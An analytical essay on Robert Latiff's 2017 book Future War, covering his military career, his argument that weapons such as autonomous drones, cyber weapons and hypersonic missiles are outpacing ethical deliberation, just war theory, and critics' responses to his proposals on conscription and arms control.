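# Robert Latiff's "Future War" (2017): Argument, Proposals and Reception

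## The author, the origins of the book and its main argument

*Future War: Preparing for the New Global Battlefield* is a short book on the ethics of new weapons by Robert H. Latiff, a retired United States Air Force major general. Alfred A. Knopf published it in September 2017. Latiff writes about artificial intelligence, cyberattacks, lasers and microwave weapons, drugs and biological changes that raise soldiers' abilities above normal, and autonomous weapons, which once activated can select and attack targets without further human action. Much of the book explains how these technologies work, but its main subject is the soldiers who will use them, the leaders who will send those soldiers into battle and the citizens in whose name they will fight. He believes that none of these groups has thought hard enough about what is coming.

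### A career among weapons

Latiff earned all three of his degrees at the University of Notre Dame, a Catholic university in Indiana: a bachelor's in physics in 1971, then a master's and, in 1974, a doctorate in materials science. He entered the Army through its officer-training programme for students. According to the U.S. Air Force's biography, *Major General Robert H. Latiff*, he then led an infantry platoon in West Germany and later commanded an ordnance detachment there. The Reilly Center's profile, *Robert Latiff*, identifies the detachment as a tactical nuclear weapons unit, whose weapons were meant for use on the battlefield rather than against enemy cities.

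After two years teaching engineering at West Point, Latiff transferred to the Air Force in 1980. There he worked on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's planned missile shield, and later ran the programme for Joint STARS, an aircraft whose radar tracks vehicles on the ground. He commanded the Cheyenne Mountain Operations Center in Colorado, which watched for air and missile attacks on North America. In 2002 he moved to the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that builds and runs American spy satellites. He first led a team of "scientists, engineers and futurists" in advanced research there, then managed systems engineering. He retired in 2006 and became chief technology officer of the space and geospatial intelligence business at the defence contractor Science Applications International Corporation.

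*Future War* is therefore an insider's criticism. Latiff had commanded a nuclear weapons unit and managed a major aircraft programme before he published any criticism of the habits of people who do such work. According to the University of Colorado's speaker page, *Major General (Ret) Bob Latiff*, he was still advising corporations, universities and the military on technology as a consultant in 2026.

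### From Iraq to a classroom at Notre Dame

In *Nobody's Ready for the Killer Robot*, a Bloomberg interview from December 2017, Tobin Harshaw asked Latiff why he had written the book more than ten years after leaving the service. Latiff replied that the idea went back to the 2003 invasion of Iraq and what he saw happen there, "not the least of which was Abu Ghraib", the prison near Baghdad where American soldiers abused detainees. It also bothered him that, in his own work in the military and in industry, he had not heard anyone ask whether they should be doing some of the research they were doing.

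Latiff gave the examples of synthetic biology, where "you don't really know the ultimate implications", and electromagnetic work that touched on humans and lethality. He found some of it "a little scary" but would not call it unethical. His narrower complaint is that nobody asked whether it was ethical. This claim rests on his memory of partly secret work, which outsiders can hardly check, but few people have attended as many of the meetings where someone might have raised the question.

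Latiff's worry led him to propose a course before he wrote the book. He told the University of Notre Dame, for its profile *Researching Ethical Warfare Technology*, that he "just picked up the phone one day" and called the Reilly Center, the university's centre for science, technology and values. According to the Reilly Center (2014), he returned to campus in 2010 to propose a class on the ethics of warfare from antiquity to the present, and the centre's director at the time, Gerald McKenny, agreed to host it. Students in The Ethics of Emerging Weapons Technologies read philosophy, history and policy alongside material on drones, cyberwarfare, robotics, data mining and soldier enhancement. Many had never had any contact with the military. Latiff told Harshaw that their first reaction to a new weapon was often that the country had to build it, and that they stepped back only when he asked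 them to think about the ethics, a change he wants the rest of the country to go through as well.

Two other pieces of work contributed to the book. In 2013 Latiff and the journalist Patrick McCloskey published an opinion article in the *Wall Street Journal* against letting machines decide to kill. In *Closer to the Robo-Rubicon*, McCloskey restates their argument that a machine can follow rules but cannot make a moral decision, so a society that lets machines decide to kill has already lowered the value of a human life. Latiff also sat on a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. In 2014 the committee published a framework for judging the ethical, legal and social issues that new military technologies raise. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had asked for the report, which somewhat complicates the picture of a defence establishment that never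 asks about such issues.

Latiff has said that the book is based "nominally but not totally" on the course. In *Technology as a Challenge to Peace*, Latiff (2022) recalls writing *Future War* in 2015 and 2016. The book appeared just after a new administration, which he calls more belligerent, had taken power in Washington, and while interest in artificial intelligence and very large datasets was growing fast. The manuscript therefore predates both the Trump presidency and most of the AI boom, and Latiff gave AI far more space in his second book.

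### How the book is built

Latiff devotes most of the book to diagnosis, judging by the table of contents that Barnes & Noble reproduces. It lists an introduction, five chapters and "A Concluding Plea", and the text ends at about page 162. The first chapter, "The New Face of War", catalogues weapons that exist or may soon exist and takes up nearly a third of the text. The second is "How We Got to Now", the third is about the soldier, and the fourth is about society and the military. The chapter of recommendations, "Where Do We Go from Here?", runs to 15 pages and the plea to four.

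The background to Latiff's catalogue of technologies is what the Pentagon called the third offset, a plan begun in 2014 to regain a military lead through autonomy, artificial intelligence and related technology. The first offset had been nuclear weapons, which made up for the Soviet Union's larger conventional forces in the 1950s; the second, from the 1970s, was precision-guided weapons and stealth. In Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *Future War*, the Air Force captain Sean Thompson recommends the first chapter as a primer on the technologies of the third. Latiff accepts the reasoning behind the plan. He told Harshaw that Russia and China had largely caught up with the second offset, and that any new American lead would not last nearly as long as the previous one. He believes that the country needs the technology but is adopting it thoughtlessly, which is a more awkward position than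 a simple call for restraint.

Latiff opens the parts of the book with short pieces of fiction. Walker Mills, a Marine Corps officer, describes three of them in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Future War*. In the first, an enemy launches a cyberattack on American infrastructure. In another, a young soldier has to take orders from a robot squad leader, and in a third, a soldier injects a powerful drug to forget disturbing moments of combat. Mills found the cyberattack familiar from earlier thrillers but thought the later scenes were better. The scenes also support the book's argument by raising questions that a list of technical specifications would not, such as who is responsible for an order given by a robot.

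The wars in these scenes look little like the Second World War. Latiff expects future wars to be "fought largely for political dominance with stealth and cunning" (quoted by Mills) and to affect civilians and institutions as much as armies. *Future War*, a summary in the Emirati military magazine Al Jundi, links this view to two Chinese colonels, Qiao Liang and Wang Xiangsui, who predicted in 1999 that the soldiers of the future would increasingly be hackers, financiers, drug smugglers and agents of private companies. This is what "new global battlefield" means in the book's subtitle. An Arabic edition came out in 2023.

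### The argument in five steps

Latiff's stated purpose, which Thompson quotes, is to show how fast weapons have changed and to "describe how these will challenge soldiers, decision makers, and the public". The case he builds runs roughly like this:

1. Weapons technology is advancing faster than people's understanding of it. Cyberwar is the clearest instance in Al Jundi's account: nobody has a settled idea of what would count as declaring one, or of how to respond to an attack, and having a well-trained army does not help with either.
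2. Technology is seductive. Publishers Weekly's review of *Future War* (2017) has Latiff calling it addictive too, and pointing to a long human record of inventing things without thinking about the consequences. The United States, he believes, often acquires the latest weapon simply in order to have it.
3. New weapons put distance between people and killing. Machines take over from humans at the front and the remaining humans work by remote control. Soldiers who do not fear death may then be readier to act unethically, and their leaders readier to fight.
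4. Leaders and the public know too little to supply the restraint that has gone missing. Since 1973 the United States has had an all-volunteer force, which recruits its soldiers and does not conscript them. Few families therefore have a personal stake in a decision for war, and this, in the account of Kirkus Reviews' *Future War*, lets politicians offer military solutions to any problem abroad.
5. Soldiers, leaders and citizens must therefore choose deliberately, and on ethical grounds, which weapons to develop and how to use them. They must also do it soon. "We are at an inflection point", Latiff writes, in a passage that George R. Lucas (2022), in *From Future War to Future Peace*, quotes, "and we may not get a second chance."

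Speed is a moral problem because nobody stops to ask questions along the way, which Latiff attributes to the seductiveness of technology. Fear used to restrain war, since soldiers might die and politicians might have to explain their deaths, but remote weapons weaken that fear. An informed public could also restrain war, but Latiff does not think the United States has one. The remaining restraint is a conscious decision to behave well.

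Some of these claims have firmer evidence than others. Lucas, a military ethicist at the US Naval Academy who disputes much else in Latiff's work, accepts that there is "more than ample documentation" for the pace of innovation. Latiff's 2022 essay gives a good historical example of the pull of technology in the American atomic bomb project, which began out of fear of a German bomb but continued to completion after Germany had surrendered. The claim about the effect of distance is more of a forecast. Latiff told an audience in Dallas in 2018 that people already see the dead of distant wars as little more than statistics, according to an account written for Southern Methodist University by Onur Kolcak, a doctoral student. That may well be true of the public, but it does not show that soldiers at a console will fight less ethically than soldiers in a trench, who have not always fought ethically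 themselves.

An obvious objection is that other countries will not hold back. In Thompson's account, Latiff replies that the United States should keep its standards even if its adversaries have none, and that its example will help to persuade them. The first reason holds even if nobody follows, because a country can refuse to do wrong whatever its enemies do. The second is a prediction, and Latiff's own writing gives it only weak support. In his 2018 policy brief *Policy on Advanced Weapons Technologies*, he observes that other nations watch American successes, copy the technology and sometimes turn it against the United States. This does not show that they would also imitate American restraint.

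In the same brief, Latiff calls the idea of deliberately halting or even slowing innovation "ridiculous". He wants ethical judgement to accompany the research from the start, and he draws his standard of judgement from a very old tradition.

### Just war theory and the law of armed conflict

Just war theory is the tradition of thought, running from Augustine and Thomas Aquinas to the present, about when war is justified and how people may fight it. Niall Michelsen, in a review of *The Future of Just War*, notes that the political theorist Michael Walzer brought it into modern debate with *Just and Unjust Wars* in 1977. Its first main part, *jus ad bellum*, concerns the decision to go to war, including whether the cause is just and whether the people deciding have the authority to do so. The second, *jus in bello*, concerns conduct once the war has begun. Soldiers can fight cleanly or commit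 atrocities whether or not their cause is just.

The law of armed conflict, also called the law of war or international humanitarian law, is the international law on conduct in war. It covers much the same ground as *jus in bello*, but it binds states and soldiers whatever their moral views. Its principles of necessity, distinction and proportionality matter most here. Suppose an enemy crew is firing rockets from a yard beside an apartment block. Necessity requires that an attack on the launcher serve a real military purpose, such as stopping the rockets. Distinction allows the commander to aim at the launcher and its crew but never at the residents. The law accepts that a strike may still kill some residents, but proportionality requires the commander to weigh the expected harm to them beforehand and forbids the strike if that harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. A small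 guided bomb might be lawful where a large one would not. If the building is full and the launcher nearly out of rockets, the lawful course may be to hold fire.

Latiff's difficulty with autonomous weapons begins at that point, since the somebody may now be a computer. When Harshaw asked which technologies raise the biggest questions in the just war tradition, Latiff named artificial intelligence and autonomy, "largely because humans are not involved". He said Augustine and Aquinas ask whether the person doing the killing has the right intention and is even authorised to kill. Aquinas set out authority and right intention as conditions for waging war, and Latiff applies them to the single act of killing. This is a natural step for a former officer, and it makes the test much harder for a machine to pass. Better sensors might one day allow a machine to tell a fighter from a child, but it is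 unclear what it would mean for software to have a right intention. Apart from the philosophy, Latiff also did not believe anyone in the business could demonstrate that such systems do what they should.

In his 2022 essay, Latiff placed *Future War* mainly under *jus in bello* because it focused on weapons and the issues they raise, and he assigned the decision to go to war to its sequel, *Future Peace*. Whether a machine may pull the trigger is a question about conduct in war, but *Future War* also covers how wars start. Latiff warns that remote weapons will make leaders more willing to fight and that an inattentive public will let them.

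## How Latiff thinks new weapons will change soldiers and weaken human judgment

Latiff's catalogue of new weapons reads in places like science fiction. The historian Christopher Clark, in *This Is a Reality, Not a Threat* (2018), an essay for The New York Review of Books, compared it to William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*. But Latiff puts actual American spending on researching, developing, testing and buying new systems at close to $200 billion a year, out of a defence budget of $600 billion. The weapons differ widely, but he worries that they will leave the people who must decide whether to use them with less time, less understanding of the weapon or less contact with its victims.

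### The weapons

An autonomous weapon compares what its cameras or radar detect with a stored or learned description of a target, and attacks when the two match. Kirkus Reviews highlights a drone that could determine in milliseconds whether something is a threat and should be destroyed. Clark lists swarms of semi-autonomous robots linked to soldiers' brains, undersea drones that seek out submarines and communication cables, and "flimmers", missiles that can both fly and swim. The moral question is whether a machine should make life-and-death choices without a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve each attack.

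Cyber weapons can destroy machinery without explosives. In the book's opening scene, which the publisher Knopf Doubleday reproduces, malicious software has infected the automatic controls of several power plants on the American East Coast. The turbines run too fast and tear themselves apart, and the operators cannot stop them. Hospitals switch to emergency generators, trains stop and Wall Street halts trading. Meanwhile, an aircraft full of explosives hits a fuelled rocket at Cape Canaveral, and commandos whom nobody can tie to a national army attack American and allied interests abroad. The rule of distinguishing fighters from civilians is hard to apply when a military base and a hospital draw power from the same grid, and lawful retaliation is just as hard when the victim does not know who attacked.

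Directed-energy weapons use lasers, microwaves or other electromagnetic energy instead of a projectile. A chemical laser heats a missile or aircraft until it buckles and explodes. The truck-mounted Active Denial System, or "pain ray", heats the fluid under people's skin. A powerful radio-frequency pulse sends damaging currents through electrical equipment over a wide area, and a nuclear explosion can do the same on a far larger scale. In Clark's account, the moral questions include what happens to children caught in a pain ray and to a hospital that a pulse shuts down. A weapon that hurts without killing is in one way better than a rifle, but soldiers may be tempted to use it on crowds they would never have shot at.

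Hypersonic missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Latiff describes a type called a boost-glide vehicle, which is launched by a rocket, separates and glides to its target so fast that shooting it down with conventional missiles is "next to impossible". These weapons matter morally mainly because they leave the defender so little time. Mills criticises Latiff for not covering hypersonic weapons, but this seems to be Mills's mistake, since Clark quotes Latiff's description of them and Thompson also mentions such vehicles.

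"Black biology" is the engineering of germs as weapons, for instance by altering a virus so that it spreads more easily or resists treatment. Latiff expects it to produce new and more dangerous pathogens, and he asks what happens if they start an epidemic. Of the weapons he discusses, this is the easiest to judge, because nobody can aim a contagious disease at soldiers alone, so its use fails the test of distinction outright. Decisions about the earlier laboratory research are harder, because similar work also serves medicine.

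Human enhancement uses drugs, implants, genetic changes or devices. Latiff's "metabolically dominant soldier" feels no pain, heals quickly, and has stronger muscles and a sharper mind. An army would value such a soldier, but the enhancements raise a moral problem because they become part of a person who will one day leave the army.

### Speed and the loss of the pause

Latiff writes that fighting will "exceed the capabilities of the human senses to collect and process data" and predicts that "the sheer speed of battle will stress decision making". The security researcher Karen Allen quotes both lines in the review essay *Communicating Threat in an Era of Speed and Fetishised Technology* (2020). The argument is that faster weapons leave less time to decide, so an army that waits for a person to approve each shot will lose to one that does not. Each side then has a reason to let machines decide,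 even if it would prefer to leave decisions to people as long as the other side did the same.

A rough calculation, which is not Latiff's, shows how faster missiles reduce the time for human judgment. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second near the ground, so a missile at Mach 5, five times that speed, covers 1.7 kilometres a second and 100 kilometres in about a minute. A cruise missile at 900 kilometres an hour takes 6 minutes 40 seconds to travel that far. If a ship detects each missile 100 kilometres away, and the crew needs 30 seconds to confirm the radar track and 30 more to brief the captain, the captain has over five and a half minutes left to think about the cruise missile, but the Mach 5 missile arrives before the briefing ends.

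According to McCloskey, this pressure has shifted the military's language from humans "in the loop" to humans "on the loop", who watch the machine and can step in. McCloskey expects the next stage to be "out of the loop", because nobody can follow dozens of networked drones at once. Over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan, American commanders and lawyers had time to confer before a drone fired because the United States controlled the sky, but they would not have that time against Russia or China.

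Allen describes how an American Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado jet near the Ali Al Saleem air base in Kuwait early in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The pilot and navigator, both in their mid-thirties, died instantly. Allen, then a journalist embedded at the base, had eaten breakfast with them that day. The Patriot system's radar was designed to react quickly to incoming ballistic missiles, and the system mistook the jet for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. Allen writes that there was "simply no time for humans to intervene".

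The original error was a misidentification, which a slow system could also have made. Speed mattered because nobody corrected the mistake before it killed two people. Allen does not say whether a soldier approved the launch. Even if one did, the case would still trouble anyone who relies on a human in the loop, because a person with a few seconds to accept or reject what a screen shows has very little chance to exercise judgment. But Allen believes the same quick reactions saved many thousands of lives from ballistic missiles during the war. A rule that the crew must always stop and check would also have led to deaths.

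Allen is even more concerned about speed in a political crisis. Governments need time to find out what happened and calm things down, and Latiff warns that "traditional deliberations and decision making are being lost". Allen cites Latiff's example of drones that have strayed into disputed areas of the East China Sea. Quick efforts to reduce tension over captured or lost drones may have worked so far, but Allen sees no guarantee that they will again. A lost drone does at least leave no dead crew for an angry public to avenge, but that advantage disappears if automatic systems on both sides respond before any official has heard of the loss.

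One proposed way to help soldiers keep up with machines is to speed up their reactions. Latiff describes enhancements wired directly into the brain that would identify targets while "bypassing other slower bodily functions", which Allen takes to mean senses such as sight and hearing. A soldier with such a device might react nearly as fast as a machine. But faster reactions don't necessarily improve judgment, and the functions bypassed include taking a second look, which can reveal that an aircraft is friendly.

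### Weapons their operators do not understand

Latiff also worries about the complexity of new weapons. In a 2019 talk, summarised in The Common Good's *Artificial Intelligence and Military Engagement*, he said that AI systems cannot explain their decisions, so people struggle to learn from the systems' failures. He also said that an enemy can fool these systems with false data, and that full testing is impossible because nobody can fully explain how they work. He added that commanders "do not very much like surprises". In *Future Peace*, he describes today's weapons more broadly as "too complex to understand even by those who employ them", as quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *New book addresses dangers of technological warfare*.

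People safely use plenty of machines they do not understand, but Latiff's concern applies to weapons because an enemy will deliberately create situations that the testers did not think of. McCloskey gives the example of fighters who wear masks, or put them on children, to confuse a robot's facial recognition. Allen mentions the argument that automation can make weapons safer, as automatic brakes do for cars. However, engineers can test brakes against nearly everything that happens on a road, and other drivers are not trying to make them fail.

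Latiff has since narrowed this argument. The philosopher Gregory Reichberg, who discussed the sequel in *Risks of Weaponry Integrated with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), thought Latiff had good reason to worry about fast weapons that use machine learning, but objected that he treated all AI as equally suspect. Latiff called this "a valid comment". He now distinguishes systems that work on orderly data in predictable fields such as logistics from systems that learn from messy, biased or sparse data. The worry about complexity therefore applies mostly to the second group, especially when such a system helps choose targets or advises a commander on whether to attack.

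In the 2019 talk, Latiff called command systems the most concerning use of AI. He argued that an AI that learned from years of aggressive military behaviour would propose more aggressive plans. The Common Good illustrates the danger with Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose computers warned in 1983 that the United States had launched several missiles. Petrov looked more closely, decided that the warning was false and may have prevented a nuclear war. He needed both time to think and enough understanding of the system to doubt it.

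### Killing at a distance

Latiff's third worry is that people will kill without risk to themselves and without seeing whom they kill. Such killing began long before drones. The Brooklyn Rail (2016) quotes the military writer M. Shane Riza, who calls killing from further away "the oldest dream of the second-oldest profession". During NATO's intervention in the Balkans, pilots flew so high that forces on the ground posed almost no threat to them.

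However, soldiers who face less danger do not always see less of the people they attack. A bomber pilot at high altitude faces little danger and sees almost nothing of the people below, while a drone pilot faces no danger but may watch a target on a screen before the strike and see the bodies afterwards. That may be why, as Kirkus notes, drone pilots can suffer trauma from the choices they face despite their distance from the target. Their distress is evidence against the simple claim that distance makes killing easy. The claim fits autonomous weapons better, because the person who launches one may never see the victim.

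Greater distance has not always meant more deaths, either. Lucas points out that weapons designers turned to smaller, more precise arms from the 1970s, and credits precision bombs and remotely piloted aircraft with much lower death tolls among fighters and civilians. Latiff accepts that precision limits the damage of a strike but suspects that it may also encourage leaders to order more strikes. If he is right, distance harms the judgment of the politicians who order strikes more than that of the operators who carry them out.

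### What happens to the soldier

The human soldier remains in Latiff's future war but becomes "a collection of data points", with sensors that track the body's responses as well as the surroundings. The book describes a young soldier who has to obey a robot squad leader. Soldiers have a duty to refuse a plainly unlawful order, and one who is unsure can ask a human sergeant for the reason, but the AI that Latiff described in 2019 could not give a reason.

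McCloskey's account of a hospital computer suggests how hard it might be to refuse a machine's instructions. The computer helps decide on treatment in intensive care, and the doctor remains formally in charge. But a doctor who overrules it and loses the patient may face a lawsuit worth millions. A private who ignored a robot's order and lost a comrade would have even less protection. Formal permission to overrule a machine is of little use if people are blamed whenever doing so ends badly.

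The case for the memory-erasing drug in Latiff's fiction is strong, since post-traumatic stress ruins lives and an army that causes an injury ought to treat it. Latiff asks whether deleting a memory violates the soldier's personal integrity. People take responsibility for what they have done partly by remembering it, and a soldier who has forgotten a killing cannot regret it or testify about it. It matters a great deal who decides, because a veteran who chooses treatment after years of nightmares is in a different position from a soldier whose commander orders an injection so that the unit can fight again the next morning. According to Al Jundi, Latiff also warns that interrogators and torturers could use the same drugs.

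Enhancement again raises the question of consent, and also of what happens to soldiers after their service. According to Publishers Weekly, Latiff predicts soldiers who live apart from society and are stronger, faster and smarter than civilians of their age. The army may not be able to reverse a genetic change when a soldier leaves. Latiff asks whether such people will settle comfortably into civilian life, but Clark fairly complains that Latiff has "little of substance to say" about how to deal with ethical issues of this kind. A serious answer would have to cover whether a recruit may refuse, whether doctors can reverse the change and who pays for the care of a body that the army has altered.

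### Why autonomy is the hardest case

Latiff singled out AI and autonomy in an interview with Harshaw. Autonomous weapons are the hardest to judge morally because with the other weapons a person still attacks, and existing moral theory can be used to judge that person. Latiff was not ranking weapons by how many people they might kill, since an engineered epidemic could be far worse. Autonomy was not his chief military concern either. He told Harshaw that electronic warfare, from jamming to destructive pulses, worried him more than any other new technology because he was not sure the United States had an advantage in it.

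Latiff bases his argument about autonomous weapons on the just war test of authority and "right intention", which he applies to each killing. A machine has no intentions, so he thinks there is nobody to apply the test to when an autonomous weapon kills.

This does not obviously follow, because somebody chose to send the weapon. According to McCloskey, the 2014 National Academies report that Latiff helped write named the Mark 48 torpedo as a weapon that could easily operate with complete lethal autonomy. A submarine commander might fire one into a stretch of sea that holds only enemy warships. The commander has authority and intends to sink a warship, so the torpedo needs no intentions of its own, any more than an artillery shell does.

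A commander might instead release a swarm over a city for two days with instructions to kill enemy fighters. The commander still intends to kill a category of people, but no one in particular. Software classifies people as fighters, perhaps in circumstances the commander never imagined. The link between what a person intends and who dies weakens steadily from the torpedo to the swarm. Latiff's claim that "humans are not involved" is therefore too strong as a general statement. Right intention alone rules out using an autonomous weapon whose behaviour the commander cannot predict, since nobody can responsibly intend a result without some idea of what it will be, but it does not rule out every autonomous weapon. The argument from intention thus depends on the argument from complexity, and better testing could weaken both.

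In 2013 Latiff and McCloskey objected that letting machines decide to kill devalues human life, an objection that would stand even if the machine picked the right target every time. But McCloskey exempts defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, and the Phalanx guns that protect American ships, arguing that people have a right to defend themselves and cannot react quickly enough. He acknowledges that these systems would also fire on an approaching aircraft with a pilot inside. If the crew's right to self-defence can justify that death, then a machine can carry out a human purpose, and it is unclear why it could not also do so when the weapon is offensive. Exempting defensive weapons does not guarantee safety either, since the Patriot that killed the Tornado's crew was a defensive weapon.

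Latiff told Harshaw in 2017 that he was "very much against lethal autonomy". In his later essay on the sequel, he wrote that AI weapons have a role in the right battlefield circumstances and under proper command. That position leaves moral responsibility with the commander and makes the commander's training and the limits on the weapon very important.

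## What Latiff asks of soldiers, leaders and citizens

Latiff later held that the commander remains morally responsible for an autonomous weapon. But commanders take orders from leaders whom voters elect. Latiff finds fault with all three groups, and most of his proposals aim to make people more attentive before a war begins.

### A public that applauds and looks away

Latiff calls the distance between the armed forces and the country they serve the "Public-Military Chasm". He complains that Americans and their media call all troops heroes, even those who have never been in combat. Mills highlights a quotation from one of Latiff's students, who thought that many of the people lining up for applause had risked their lives about as much as a shop clerk in a rough neighbourhood.

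In the Dakota Digital Academy's *Committed to the Fight?*, an essay from about 2022, Latiff reports that 40 per cent of American voters did not know in 2018 that their country was still fighting in Afghanistan. He also cites surveys of people aged 18 to 29, which found that most supported using force in various crises but only 15 per cent were willing to serve.

Other writers describe the same gap. According to *From Citizen Soldier to Secular Saint* (2021), volunteers from less than 1 per cent of the population had fought all of the country's wars over the previous 19 years. War on the Rocks cites polls from October 2002, when 53 per cent of Americans supported the coming attack on Iraq but only 26 per cent wanted a draft if a war required more troops. Someone can sensibly support a war and want volunteers to fight it, so these figures do not prove that people judge wars carelessly when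 they do not expect to fight. *From Citizen Soldier to Secular Saint* notes that soldiers prefer a volunteer force too.

Latiff criticizes politicians just as harshly. He calls the case for invading Iraq in 2003 a "stunning display of dishonesty by our leaders", and in his 2022 essay he writes that the military has become mainly a tool of politicians because the public is so little involved. Iraq fits this argument poorly, since Americans were paying attention to that war when it began. Latiff's explanation is that people ignore military matters until they feel threatened, then demand action with too little thought. If he is right, the public would need to know more about military matters as well as pay more attention to them.

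Latiff argues that isolation also harms the military, because officers who have little contact with civilian life may come to think themselves better than the people they serve. In *Committed to the Fight?*, he goes further and suggests that a professional force with few ties to the public must keep proving its relevance, and that fighting wars is one way to do so. This is the weakest part of his diagnosis, because he offers no case of American commanders seeking a war for that reason. Most citizens and politicians learn about the military through the media. According to Thompson in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Latiff therefore gives journalists the job of educating society about technology and ethical warfare, and accuses them of shirking it.

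### Restraint and education

Latiff first asks leaders to keep American standards even against enemies who have none. In his 2018 policy brief, he turned this into a procedure. When developing any new technology, government agencies and their suppliers would have to schedule an analysis of how people might misuse it, what ethical questions its use would raise and how to limit the harm. For weapons, they would also look for possible violations of treaties and the law of armed conflict. Outside experts in ethics and law would review selected programmes, including secret ones, and agencies would have to justify keeping information classified.

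This is his most practical proposal, and it addresses his complaint that nobody in his meetings asked whether the research was right. But the brief gives the reviewers no power to stop a programme, so a manager with a deadline could file the analysis and carry on.

Patrick Bratton, one of the critics who discussed *Future Peace* with Latiff, asked whether American restraint would be enough and how other countries would respond. Latiff replied that it would be unrealistic to expect his recommendations to make the world peaceful. But he wrote that the United States often shows other countries a way forward, and that its aggressiveness and spending on new weapons often prompt similar behavior from them. In the same essay he describes Russia as willing to use any type of weapon without regard to moral issues, and the American example is unlikely to influence such a government.

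Latiff also wants the government to spend more on teaching science and technology. His model is the National Defense Education Act, which President Eisenhower signed in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Mills sees nostalgia for the Cold War in this proposal and thinks Latiff overlooks private companies such as SpaceX, which now provide much of the country's technical lead. But Mills agrees that political leaders know too little about technology. At a Senate hearing in 2018, for example, Mark Zuckerberg had to explain that Facebook could be free because it ran advertisements.

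Scientific education does not guarantee good judgment about war. Latiff opens one chapter with lines from *The Best and the Brightest*, David Halberstam's history of the highly educated officials who took the United States into Vietnam. Latiff's experience as a teacher is better evidence for education, since his students had second thoughts about new weapons once he asked them about the ethics. But that supports teaching ethics more than it supports spending on science. Latiff concedes that low levels of education would probably take generations to fix.

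### Who decides on war, and who fights it

Latiff wants Congress to replace the 2001 Authorization for the Use of Military Force, the legal basis for American counterterrorism operations since the attacks of 11 September. Barbara Lee, the only member of Congress to vote against it, feared an "open-ended war with neither an exit strategy nor a focused target". Mills thinks events proved Lee right but objects that Latiff does not say which current operations a new law should approve. In 2019 Mills thought a narrower law was becoming more likely. Congress repealed the 1991 and 2002 authorizations for war against Iraq in December 2025 but left the 2001 law in place.

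Judging by Latiff's own examples of bad decisions, replacing the 2001 authorization would do less than he hopes. He complains that leaders dragged the country into Libya in 2011, but a new law would not have prevented that intervention, because President Obama relied on his constitutional powers rather than the 2001 law. It would not have prevented the invasion of Iraq either, because Congress debated and passed a separate authorization beforehand.

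Latiff would also employ far fewer private military contractors from companies such as Blackwater and Triple Canopy. This fits his diagnosis, because a government that hires guards can send fewer soldiers and attract less notice. He would move many military tasks to the State Department, which would staff them partly from a new reserve force. Mills objects that Latiff does not say how to pay for any of it, and that the whole list sounds like a speech by "a candidate facing a surplus". Moving tasks to the State Department also would not end the use of contractors by itself, since the Blackwater guards who killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Baghdad's Nisour Square in 2007 were working for that department.

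The most far-reaching proposal is mandatory national service. Latiff argues that people who might have to fight would watch foreign policy more closely. In *Committed to the Fight?* he doubts that a generation subject to the draft would have tolerated two decades of war in Iraq and Afghanistan. But the United States had a draft when it entered the Vietnam War and still fought there for years. Latiff says the toll of that war took time to become unbearable, which suggests that a draft may do more to end wars than to prevent them. A draft might have even less effect in the wars he predicts. If machines do most of the fighting, few conscripts will be in danger, and their families will have little more reason to object than they have now.

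Mills finds it odd to call for conscription in a book about the growing complexity of warfare. Complex weapons need people who stay long enough to master them, and Mills credits the volunteer force with helping to produce America's admired sergeants. Mills also wrote that countries including China, Russia, Germany and Norway had ended conscription or begun to move away from it. This second argument looks weaker now. Latiff lists Russia and China among at least 60 countries with some form of conscription, and Norway never abolished it. Sweden brought it back in 2017 and Latvia in 2023, and Croatia's parliament voted in 2025 to restore two months of compulsory training. Under a German law that took effect in January 2026, young men must answer a questionnaire about military service, but service stays voluntary unless parliament decides otherwise.

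But these countries want more soldiers because they fear Russia, whereas Latiff wants a draft to restrain his own government. Sweden and Norway also select only a small part of each age group, while Latiff would take everyone, with "no exceptions". About four million Americans turn 18 each year, roughly three times the number on active duty, so the armed forces could not use most of them. The rest could do a year of civilian service, such as planting trees, but that would not give their families much reason to oppose a war.

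Latiff has looked at ways to make a draft politically possible. He cites the writer Amy Shafer's idea of tying it to an annual vote on the use of force, so that the draft would return if Congress failed to pass a new authorization. That would get the public's attention, but Congress could avoid the draft by authorizing force again every year. Congress never seriously considered the more than 100 recommendations on military and public service from a national commission it had created in 2017. In his reply to critics, Latiff conceded that any conscription is "highly unlikely" without a direct attack on the United States, but he still wants a public discussion of it.

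### Arms control instead of a ban

Latiff opposes lethal autonomy. When campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons contacted him, he told them that their intention was right but their approach was wrong. He told Harshaw that he did not think bans ever worked or that developed countries would join one, and that work on the weapons would go underground. He would rather have the United States, Russia and China agree to limit what they build, admit inspectors and stop the technology from spreading. He accepted that North Korea and groups such as Islamic State would eventually get some of it anyway.

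Bans and arms control differ less than Latiff suggests. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a ban with inspections, and its members have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, although Syria used chemical weapons after joining. Arms control also needs the consent of the powers that Latiff expects to refuse a ban. His approach does have one advantage, because a government allowed to keep some of its weapons has less to lose by letting inspectors see them.

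Harshaw raised the harder problem of verification. Nuclear weapons require large factories and rare materials, but a government can easily hide work on software. Latiff called this "the question of the day" and admitted he had no neat answer. He pointed to the flights Russia and the United States then made over each other's territory, and suggested that inspectors visit laboratories, since the major powers are good at estimating what a rival's technology can do. The United States left the treaty allowing those flights in 2020, and Russia followed in 2021.

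Inspectors could count drones, but they would struggle to tell how an army intends to use them. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security in July 2026, describes the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can apparently carry out a whole mission by themselves. The company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. The same drone could therefore be legal or illegal under a treaty depending on a setting or an order, either of which an army could change after the inspectors left. Even after an attack, it may be unclear whether a drone acted autonomously. A UN report in 2021 suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to an operator, but the manufacturer disputes that they acted autonomously.

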